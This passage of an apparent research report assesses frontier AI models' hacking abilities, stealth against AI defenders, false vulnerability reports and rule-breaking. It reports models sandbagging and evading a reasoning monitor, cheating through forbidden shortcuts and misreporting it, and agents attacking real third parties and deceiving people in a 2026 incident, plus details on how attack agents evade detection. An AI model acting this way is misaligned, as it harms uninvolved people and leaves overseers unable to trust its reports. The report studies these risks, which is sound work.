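| Weak orchestration of long attacks | 59% success on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% |
| Trouble with hardened targets in Irregular's tests | Still no success against fully hardened targets |
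| Weak operational security (avoiding detection) | 52% on evasion tasks, with no clear improvement |

The same card reports both Irregular's failures on hardened targets and OpenAI's two successes. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI gave the model web access, its highest reasoning setting and more than a day on the browser, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The targets also differed, and Irregular's hardest category contained only seven challenges. The model failed all seven, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%. Irregular's result is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot hack the best-protected products.

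The evasion scores have hardly changed. In July, Irregular reported 54% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later round of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol's own score differed by five points between the two rounds, which is more than the gap between the models in either round. Over the same three generations, the success rate on CyScenarioBench more than doubled. This contrast is the strongest support in the developers' published results for the view that stealth is a separate problem.

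### Tests that OpenAI retired or changed

OpenAI's newer system cards also use different tests, which makes it harder to track a weakness over time. For its internal CTF test, OpenAI picked 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Five months after that model's release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. OpenAI retired the test in September, along with CVE-Bench, because both were saturated.

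OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test consistency, measured as the average success of single attempts. It explained that a consistent model might evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts. OpenAI also retired VulnLMP, the test that showed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor judgement, in favour of other automated tests and the expert assessments, so there is no published VulnLMP score for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's 15 internal cyber ranges were already missing from the tests listed in the July card. In each range, a model must plan an attack on a realistic network, exploit weaknesses of the kind found in practice, and chain the exploits together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counted a range as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded, then reported a combined pass rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each range would pass about 81% of the ranges. At 25%, it would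 pass about 99%. A high combined pass rate therefore shows that a model can chain steps together, but the model may still fail most of its attempts.

The tests that replaced these also have problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but got full credit by recalling a different one and using that to run its own code. OpenAI also credits a model for everything it achieves across five attempts, so the scores don't measure consistency and aren't comparable with CAISI's.

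To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised.

OpenAI's new test, SRE-Bench, measures reverse engineering, which the March 2026 list named as a weak spot. It contains 262 compiled programs made from 19 privately written ones, so solutions are unlikely to be in the training data. A model has to meet six objectives for each program. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved all but 2 programs (99.2%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all but 82 (68.7%). Programs made from the same original resemble each other, so the test is less varied than its size suggests. Even so, the results are strong evidence that this gap in knowledge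 has nearly closed for programs of this kind.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, uses real and mostly unknown flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra still failed on 9 of the 14 parsers (programs that read files) in the test.

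Scores can change between cards even when the model and the name of the test stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (about 10%) in the July card and 34 of 226 (15%) in the September card. Irregular says the number of challenges varied slightly in July because some devices were unavailable, but that can't account for 15 more successes. The set of challenges, the scaffold or the version of the model may also have changed. GPT-6 Astra's score of 38% is about four times Sol's July score, but about 2.5 times the score the September card compares it with.

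### Mythos Preview and its reviewers

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap both in finding vulnerabilities and in exploiting them, but many people suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for each claim and found the one about exploitation much better supported. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often exploit a flaw to execute arbitrary code with minimal information about the flaw, which earlier models rarely managed.

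The evidence on finding flaws comes largely from companies that Anthropic gave early access to its model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found any new class of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw can be much easier than searching a whole program for one, so AISLE's finding only partly undercuts Anthropic's claim.

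Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mainly in making fewer false reports and judging better how serious a flaw is. A model that can build exploits can use them to check whether a suspected flaw is real. If Epoch AI is right, progress in exploitation also reduces false reports, at least where a working exploit can show whether the flaw is real. The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false reports they received. Curl received only four, but those were four of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported there, and the fifth was minor.

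XBOW, a cybersecurity company, also had access to Mythos Preview and compared six leading models on its own private test of web exploits. This test is more independent than Anthropic's because XBOW chose the tasks. But Epoch AI could not confirm further details, and XBOW reported odds of success instead of success rates, which can make a difference look larger. For example, a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1.

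Anthropic described the next model, Mythos 5, with more restraint. It wrote that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. The three models' CyScenarioBench scores fit this description. This restraint suggests that Anthropic does not exaggerate every release.

CyScenarioBench also allows a rare comparison between developers, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores in different companies' reports are comparable. Google DeepMind reported a score of 0% in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta reported the same score for Muse Spark. These scores show how recently leading companies' models could not complete a single scenario. They don't show what Google's and Meta's models can do now, because both companies have newer models.

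### How far outsiders confirm the ratings

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their models' hacking abilities. A reputation for dangerous skill can attract customers and investors, but a high rating can lead to expensive delays and restrictions. OpenAI says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and that it restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The company had avoided such steps in July by rating GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so that rating is worth comparing with outside assessments.

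Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 or slightly better, and that it still struggled with hardened targets. AISI, which had early access, reported a score of 95% on its expert CTF tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, but both figures have margins of error of about 10 points or more. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

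AISI also tested the model on another range, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine and no outdated network protocols. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if it was already inside them and had been told to attack. That is some way short of the Critical definition, and the model's later failure in every Zero Energy run also suggested that it did not meet that definition.

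AISI's Zero Energy results also support the Critical rating of the two Astra models. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the results show the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal, which is one of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating. OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests mainly addressed the other condition, developing exploits for unknown flaws. Together, the tests provide evidence on both conditions, although Zero Energy had no defenders and AISI had turned off some of its protections.

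Developers also have better access to records of how an agent succeeded or failed. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's interface, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated attacks. Without them, an outside tester can see which commands an agent ran but may not know why it dropped a lead or forgot a finding. OpenAI could use its own records to measure how often each model loops or loses context, which would be more informative about those weaknesses than another success rate.

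Even full records may not reveal that a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably.

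The model has also held back without any such instruction. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that it underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The risk may be growing, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A flat score, like the one for evasion, could therefore in principle reflect unwillingness as well as inability. Successes on new targets are easier to interpret, because a model can't produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw without the skill to do it.

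## Tests with defenders watching

Irregular's evasion score is one of the few published results on stealth, because most tests give an agent no reason to avoid detection. In 2026 a few research groups added defenders or graded how carefully agents worked, and found that the agents were mostly noisy. But the two most detailed experiments used only Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as the attacker, so they can't show whether newer models are quieter.

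### What undefended tests leave out

The ranges on which AISI tested Mythos Preview in April had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. The ranges it used to compare open-weight models with closed ones also had no active defenders or defensive software, and it described the targets that GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview broke into as "small, undefended enterprise networks". An agent that sets off a thousand alerts on such a network gets the same score as one that sets off none, so a high score is not evidence for or against stealth.

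In April, AISI also promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy partly fulfilled this, with automatic protection but nobody to act on alerts.

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI also used agents to search its own research platform for weaknesses. The agents worked on a test copy with the same detection systems as the live platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access and trying to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour.

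The exercise suggests that an agent may not need any skill at hiding if the monitoring is basic enough, although it was not a test of stealth. Better monitoring does catch agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a test in July 2026.

### Attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

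They first used simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, with an hour for each attack. They tried three ways of placing the defenders.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

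Guarding a single machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use one of several equivalent machines instead. By the study's count, these defenders protected 30% to 40% of the flags, but that includes ten flags the attacker failed to find even without a defender. One defending agent in control of everything worked as well as 30 separate agents and cost far less ($1.31 rather than $63 with Opus 4.6).

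The zeros in the table are poor evidence about detection. These defenders closed off network access within minutes, before the attacker had a secure foothold, and on the larger network they made every server unreachable. A real company couldn't do that to a website its customers use. The attacks failed mainly because there was no way in, so even an undetectable attacker would have failed.

The second, more informative set of experiments used two professional training networks from the company CYBER RANGES, one modelled on an ordinary business and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes early, with administrator logins and a map of the network.

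| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Business | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Business | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All 15, plus one outside the original plan |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

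On the business network, the Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours to notice the attacker and never contained it. The defender had changed users' passwords but left a default login on the monitoring system, where the attacker found one of the new passwords in the logs. The attack still took almost three times as long as without a defender. The attacker reached 6 machines, compared with 11 without a defender, but the defender may not explain the difference, because an earlier undefended session also reached only 6 after some workstations crashed.

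The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, six times as fast (ten times, according to the study's summary). It then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker did as well as if there had been no defender.

On the healthcare and government network, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attacker, but the attacker took no machines in that run either, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Each pairing was run only once, so luck could also explain some of these differences.

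Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker, Opus 4.6, to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts. That is the study's most useful finding for this report's question. Because of the noise, the researchers conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a more careful intruder.

An academic test of AI defenders had a similar limit. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials of an attack inspired by the ransomware group DarkSide, and their defenders contained it in 13. In four of the five failures, the defender's report did not fit the required format, and in the fifth, the defender decided not to act. So at most one failure could have happened because the attack looked harmless.

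### How long agents went unnoticed

In June, many of the same researchers measured stealth directly in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). They had Opus 4.6 imitate five government-linked hacking groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. Each imitation attacked both training networks twice, once against each defender, for 20 runs in total. They measured stealth as the time between the attacker's first action and the defender's first alert or response.

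| Network and defender | Runs in which the defender noticed | Time until it noticed | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 2 to 8 |
| Business, alias2-mini | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 6 to 12 |
| Healthcare and government, Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 minutes | 0 |
| Healthcare and government, alias2-mini | 1 of 2 (no measurement in three runs) | 16 minutes | 0 to 2 |

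The defender noticed the attack in 13 runs, after a median of about 30 minutes, usually because of scans or repeated password guesses. In four runs the defender never noticed (the study's text gives three, but its detailed results list four).

Early detection did not mean a better outcome. In the run with the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, the attacker still went on to take all 12 machines. In another run, the attacker imitating Lazarus took over the whole business network in 84 minutes without the Opus 4.6 defender detecting it. On the other network, attackers made almost no progress whether or not they were detected, because barriers between its parts kept them at the edge.

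Time to detection depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. alias2-mini never detected one attacker that made more than 80,000 login attempts, even though that attack was not stealthy. To compare two attacking models, a tester would have to run both against the same defender on the same network, but Balassone and colleagues used only one attacking model.

Several of the five groups are known for hiding their activity well, and the agents' instructions described how each group operates, but none of the 20 runs showed the usual methods of concealment. In eight of the ten runs on the business network, the agent did take control of the defender's management software, which hid some of its later activity from network monitoring. Balassone and colleagues call this an emergent form of stealth. But the agents may have chosen the software because it was a convenient way to control many machines,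 not because it hid them. Taking it over also depended on default logins that the defender had left in place.

Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which sells AI agents for security work, and people from CYBER RANGES took part in both. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that undefended ranges are out of date and that networks need AI defenders. The researchers did publish embarrassing failures by Alias Robotics' own model, which makes selective reporting less likely. Still, both studies used the company's scaffold and the same two training networks, so together they are much weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

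### Solving a task without leaving traces

StealthBench grades the attacker's conduct rather than a defender's reaction. Security researchers Dawson and Wood built its 14 tasks from 11 mistakes that agents had made in real security work. An agent can solve each task carefully or carelessly. Three language models read the full record of each run, and the run fails on stealth if at least two of them find a serious lapse. Lapses include leaking a stolen password, sending information that identifies the attacker, and deleting the target's data.

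Dawson and Wood scored 771 runs by eight models. The last column here comes from dividing the clean solutions by all solutions.

| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Share of solutions that were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 85% |
| V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 61% |
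| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 35% | 85% |

Dawson and Wood conclude that skill and stealth are largely independent. The two models that solved the fewest tasks were the cleanest when they succeeded, but this is probably partly because of which tasks they could solve. Some tasks have an obvious solution that is also quiet, so a weak model that solves only these will look careful. All eight models solved one such task cleanly every time. By contrast, agents succeeded in 70% of runs on another task, but none of their solutions was clean.

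The instructions never mentioned stealth, so these scores measure how quiet agents are by default, not how quiet they could be if asked. The tests used no real detection software, and the judges included three of the models under test. The three judges were unanimous on 88% of runs, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but a human defender might not have noticed the same things. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its low score.

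### Whether newer models are quieter

StealthBench includes only one model from each family, so it can't show a trend. The only published comparison of model generations on evasion appears to be Irregular's, in which scores barely changed. This is evidence against a large improvement, but the comparison covers only one developer's models and a few evasion tasks, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

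Some CyScenarioBench scenarios contain monitoring tools, so the jump in scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is evidence for the opposite conclusion, though less direct. GPT-6 Astra may have avoided the monitoring more often, recovered better after setting it off, or improved only in scenarios where monitoring mattered little. The published scores don't show which of these explains the jump.

No comparable measurement of change exists for models other than OpenAI's. The March 2026 observation that AI attacks set off noticeable alerts therefore hasn't been confirmed or refuted for most models released since.

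### The argument over stealth

People who expect stealth to remain a weakness point first to missing feedback. When an exploit fails, the agent sees an error message and can try something else. But when the agent sets off an alarm, the alert goes to the defender, so the agent usually doesn't know it has made a mistake and can't correct it. It also can't learn from the mistake in training unless somebody records it.

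Some warnings are visible, though, and agents have misread them. Dawson and Wood examined eight careless runs, chosen because the agents explained their reasoning. When a target limited the rate of requests, agents tended to treat the limit as an obstacle to get around instead of a sign that they were attracting attention. In another run, the agent kept testing after it had the flag and altered an existing project. Eight selected runs can't show how common this is, and a 30-second limit on commands made it awkward for agents to wait. But these are failures of judgement, and more feedback would not necessarily fix them.

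Mistakes in stealth are also harder to undo than failed exploits. Suppose an attack has $k$ steps and the agent can retry each one. Every try has a probability $a$ of setting off an alert that ends the attack, and otherwise succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of finishing is

$$P = \left(\frac{(1-a)\,p}{a+(1-a)\,p}\right)^k$$

For an attack with 32 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per try | 1% risk of an alert per try | 0.1% risk of an alert per try |
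|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 73% |
| 50% | 53% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% | 97% |

A more skilled agent is caught less often, even if each action is just as noisy, because it needs fewer actions. Newer models waste less effort, so they have probably become somewhat harder to catch even without getting better at stealth. But if each try carries a 1% risk of being caught, even an agent that never fails a step would finish only 72% of the time, and it could improve on that only by becoming quieter.

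The formula underestimates the attacker's chances when defenders respond badly, because a single error ends an operation only if somebody can act on the alert in time. In Balassone and colleagues' runs on the business network, the defender noticed seven of the ten attacks, but all seven still ended in a compromise.

The third argument is about what training and tests reward. Dawson and Wood suggest that models learn to find and prove a vulnerability, with no penalty for the traces they leave. They present this as a hypothesis because their study can't separate the effect of training from those of prompts and scaffolds. If they are right, the weakness could disappear once developers start penalizing those traces.

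That is also the main reply from people who see unreliability as an engineering gap. A range with monitoring software can count alerts automatically, so a developer could subtract them from the reward:

$$R = s - \lambda m$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the number of alerts, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per alert. Reinforcement learning would favour successful attacks that trigger fewer alerts. The agent would not need to see the alerts during the attack, as long as the training system counted them afterwards.

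This reply is convincing for alerts that a program can count, but less so for a human analyst who finds something odd a week later, because reproducing that thousands of times in training is slow and expensive. If the penalty is too high, the agent can do best by attempting nothing. An agent might also learn the blind spots of one monitoring system without becoming quieter in general. Dawson and Wood raise a similar concern about their own test, where agents could learn to look clean to the judges while still making the same mistakes.

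Balassone and colleagues propose training attacking and defending agents against each other, so that the defender changes as the attacker adapts. They have not tried it, and they warn that such training can take an extremely long time to settle on good strategies. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent that learns to stay quiet around simulated defenders will also stay quiet around unfamiliar ones. To find out, researchers would have to train a model with and without the penalty, then test both versions against monitoring that neither had encountered. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

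Attackers don't need an agent that can avoid detection on its own, because a person can supply the caution it lacks. The NCSC forecast that by 2027 skilled attackers would "highly likely" use AI automation to help them evade detection, but it expected them to stay involved in advanced attacks.

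## False reports and broken rules in newer models

A person can make up for an agent's lack of caution only if the agent reports its findings accurately and stays on the targets the operator chose. Newer models seem to make fewer false reports, at least about software flaws they can test. They have not become steadily better at following rules, and Mythos 5, one of the strongest hacking models of mid-2026, strayed much further from them than older models did.

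### False reports about software flaws

Most of the evidence on false reports comes from defenders who use models to search code for vulnerabilities. A false positive is a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one.

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories through Anthropic's early-access programme. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a model told to look for bugs will usually report some whether or not the code has any, and findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumber solid ones. Mythos Preview hedged less and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw. Cloudflare gives no false-positive rates, so the evidence for this improvement is the opinion of experienced users.

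Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) has the largest count. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those.

| Result of the check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but not confirmed as that severe | 493 | 28.1% |
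| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

The model seldom reported a flaw that did not exist, but it apparently overrated nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic gives no such figures for an older model, so this low rate of false reports can't be compared with an earlier one. The evidence that the rate has fallen is mainly the impressions of Cloudflare and others, which Epoch AI also relied on.

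The results for curl were much worse, with only one of five reported flaws confirmed. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts that bug as a fourth false positive. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false.

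If 9.4% of findings were false everywhere, three or more false ones out of five would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time. The likeliest explanation is that curl has few flaws left to find. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the places a model examines are really flawed, and the model reports a share $s$ of the flawed places and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of its reports that are valid is

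$$V = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

A hypothetical model reports 80% of real flaws and also reports 1% of harmless places as flaws. The last column shows the results after adding a test that removes 95% of the false reports but also 10% of the true ones.

| Places that are really flawed | Valid reports, untested | Valid reports, tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 59% |

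The same model looks far less reliable on well-audited code than on neglected code. Other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was looking for bugs they had missed.

Stenberg was still complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports at the start of 2026, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. By May he was receiving many good reports from researchers who used AI. Better models probably helped, but the people sending the reports may also have become more careful.

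### What a working exploit can check

According to Cloudflare, Mythos Preview tests a suspected flaw by writing code that should trigger it and running that code in an isolated workspace. If the program doesn't behave as predicted, the model revises its hypothesis and tries again. Other leading models found many of the same bugs in the same scaffold, but they tended to stop after writing a thoughtful description, without showing whether anyone could exploit the bug.

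A test of this kind can't settle everything. Curl's three false positives were shortcomings that its documentation already told users about. Running the code would have confirmed the behaviour, and it still wouldn't have been a vulnerability, because that depends on what the developers promised. (In the curl scan, the model checked its findings by rereading the source code.)

Better software around the model also reduces false reports. Cloudflare uses a second agent, with different instructions, to try to disprove each finding, and reports that this works far better than telling one agent to be careful. Such checks can still miss false findings, as ARTEMIS's module did.

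There is much less evidence about agents attacking a network, where many findings are harder to test. The agent in a 2025 espionage campaign fabricated some results, but nobody appears to have published a count of such fabrications across model generations.

### AISI's count of forbidden shortcuts

Agents also misjudge what they are allowed to do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking a system other than the target. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

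AISI used another language model as a monitor. It read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and marked any action that broke the rules. All five models cheated, although none of the tasks encouraged it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

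| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The three generations of OpenAI models show no trend. Even if all the runs were independent, the differences between the generations would be small enough to be due to chance. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training details matter more.

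The rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If it caught 80% of them and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. AISI checked the monitor against examples people had identified, but didn't report in its post what share the monitor missed.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to reason at length. False reports about software may be getting rarer, but these models still gave unreliable accounts of their own conduct.

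### The incident of July 2026

AISI counts a web search for the answer and an attack on an outside system as one cheating run each. The incident AISI disclosed in August showed how serious the worst cases could be.

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

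Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Mythos 5 strayed in 21% of its runs, which would be compatible with a true rate of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. But some agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online, so the runs weren't entirely independent, and one bad run could lead to another.

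Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Those choices made the actions possible, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 strayed much more often than the others in the same test.

The instructions also did not say how the agents could use the internet, though they named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, according to OpenAI (2026). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agents had to go out of scope to complete the task. Other agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions was necessary for the task.

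### Whether later models are better

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to compare models under more equal conditions. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task, and the agent could go on to attack an uninvolved third party. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model carried out the attack in full, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it did not.

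| Model | Runs | Went all the way | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
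| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's models got worse with each generation. GPT-5.5's perfect record is weak evidence of restraint, because the model mostly held back when it thought the attack wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated about equally often in AISI's July count, so serious violations can increase even when the overall rate of cheating stays the same.

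Mythos 5 behaved much worse than Anthropic's earlier models, and later ones behaved much better. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. GPT-6 Astra's figure may overstate how badly it would behave on a real network, because its reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that the safeguards OpenAI deploys would probably have blocked much of what the model did.

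Anthropic ran its own simulation, modelled on a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's results point in the same direction, but its rates of 1% and 0.3% are far below 30%. The rates evidently depend so much on the scenario that none of them can serve as a model's general rate of misconduct.

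Part of the failure is a kind of false report. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the people it targeted were simulated, and the faulty arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued all supported that conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models argued this way less often, so lack of ability doesn't explain it. Building a working exploit doesn't prevent this error, because the exploit works just as well on the wrong target.

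Some evidence supports the view that this is an engineering gap. Anthropic found that such biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and that additional alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend) reduces it. Explicit instructions also help. Researchers resumed the AISI incident in simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes, such as that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With these clarifications alone, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers also added an outright instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), which is a large improvement but still too often for an operator to rely on the agent.

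### Persistence as a cause

Newer agents can finish long attacks because they don't give up as early as older ones did, but longer runs also give them more time to go wrong. If the risk were a constant 1% an hour, an agent would leave its scope in about 0.3% of 20-minute runs, 10% of 10-hour runs and 29% of 34-hour runs. The runs in the incidents that Anthropic investigated lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Longer runs could therefore produce more violations even if the models' judgement stayed the same.

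Agents seem more likely to break rules once the permitted routes have failed. Opus 4.7 spent most of one session on its proper target before it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. It broke into outside systems only after a fault in the test software had kept it from stopping. When Anthropic replayed an incident involving an unreleased model and gave the model a legitimate way to quit, it quit every time within four turns of learning that its original target was down.

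These cases suggest that some of the danger comes from scaffolds that leave an agent no way to give up, though they can't show how much. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published rates of straying per hour of work, which would separate the effect of longer runs from that of worse judgement. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because rates in AISI's simulated scenarios ranged from 0% to 60% even though every model had similar limits.

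### Whether an attacker would mind

Rule-breaking may not be a limitation in a hacking agent used by criminals, who have no authorised scope to respect. An agent that ignores prohibitions is less likely to refuse and may try routes that a more obedient agent would rule out. Real attackers sometimes reach a company through an uninvolved supplier, and they might welcome an agent that did so without being told to.

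In AISI's incident, however, the detours hurt the attack. AISI found that the most serious attempts all failed. A member of the public recognised the malicious code and warned others, and the unusual traffic led AISI to shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. A spy whose agent behaved like this could lose the whole operation, and a penetration-testing firm could be sued by a company that never agreed to a test.

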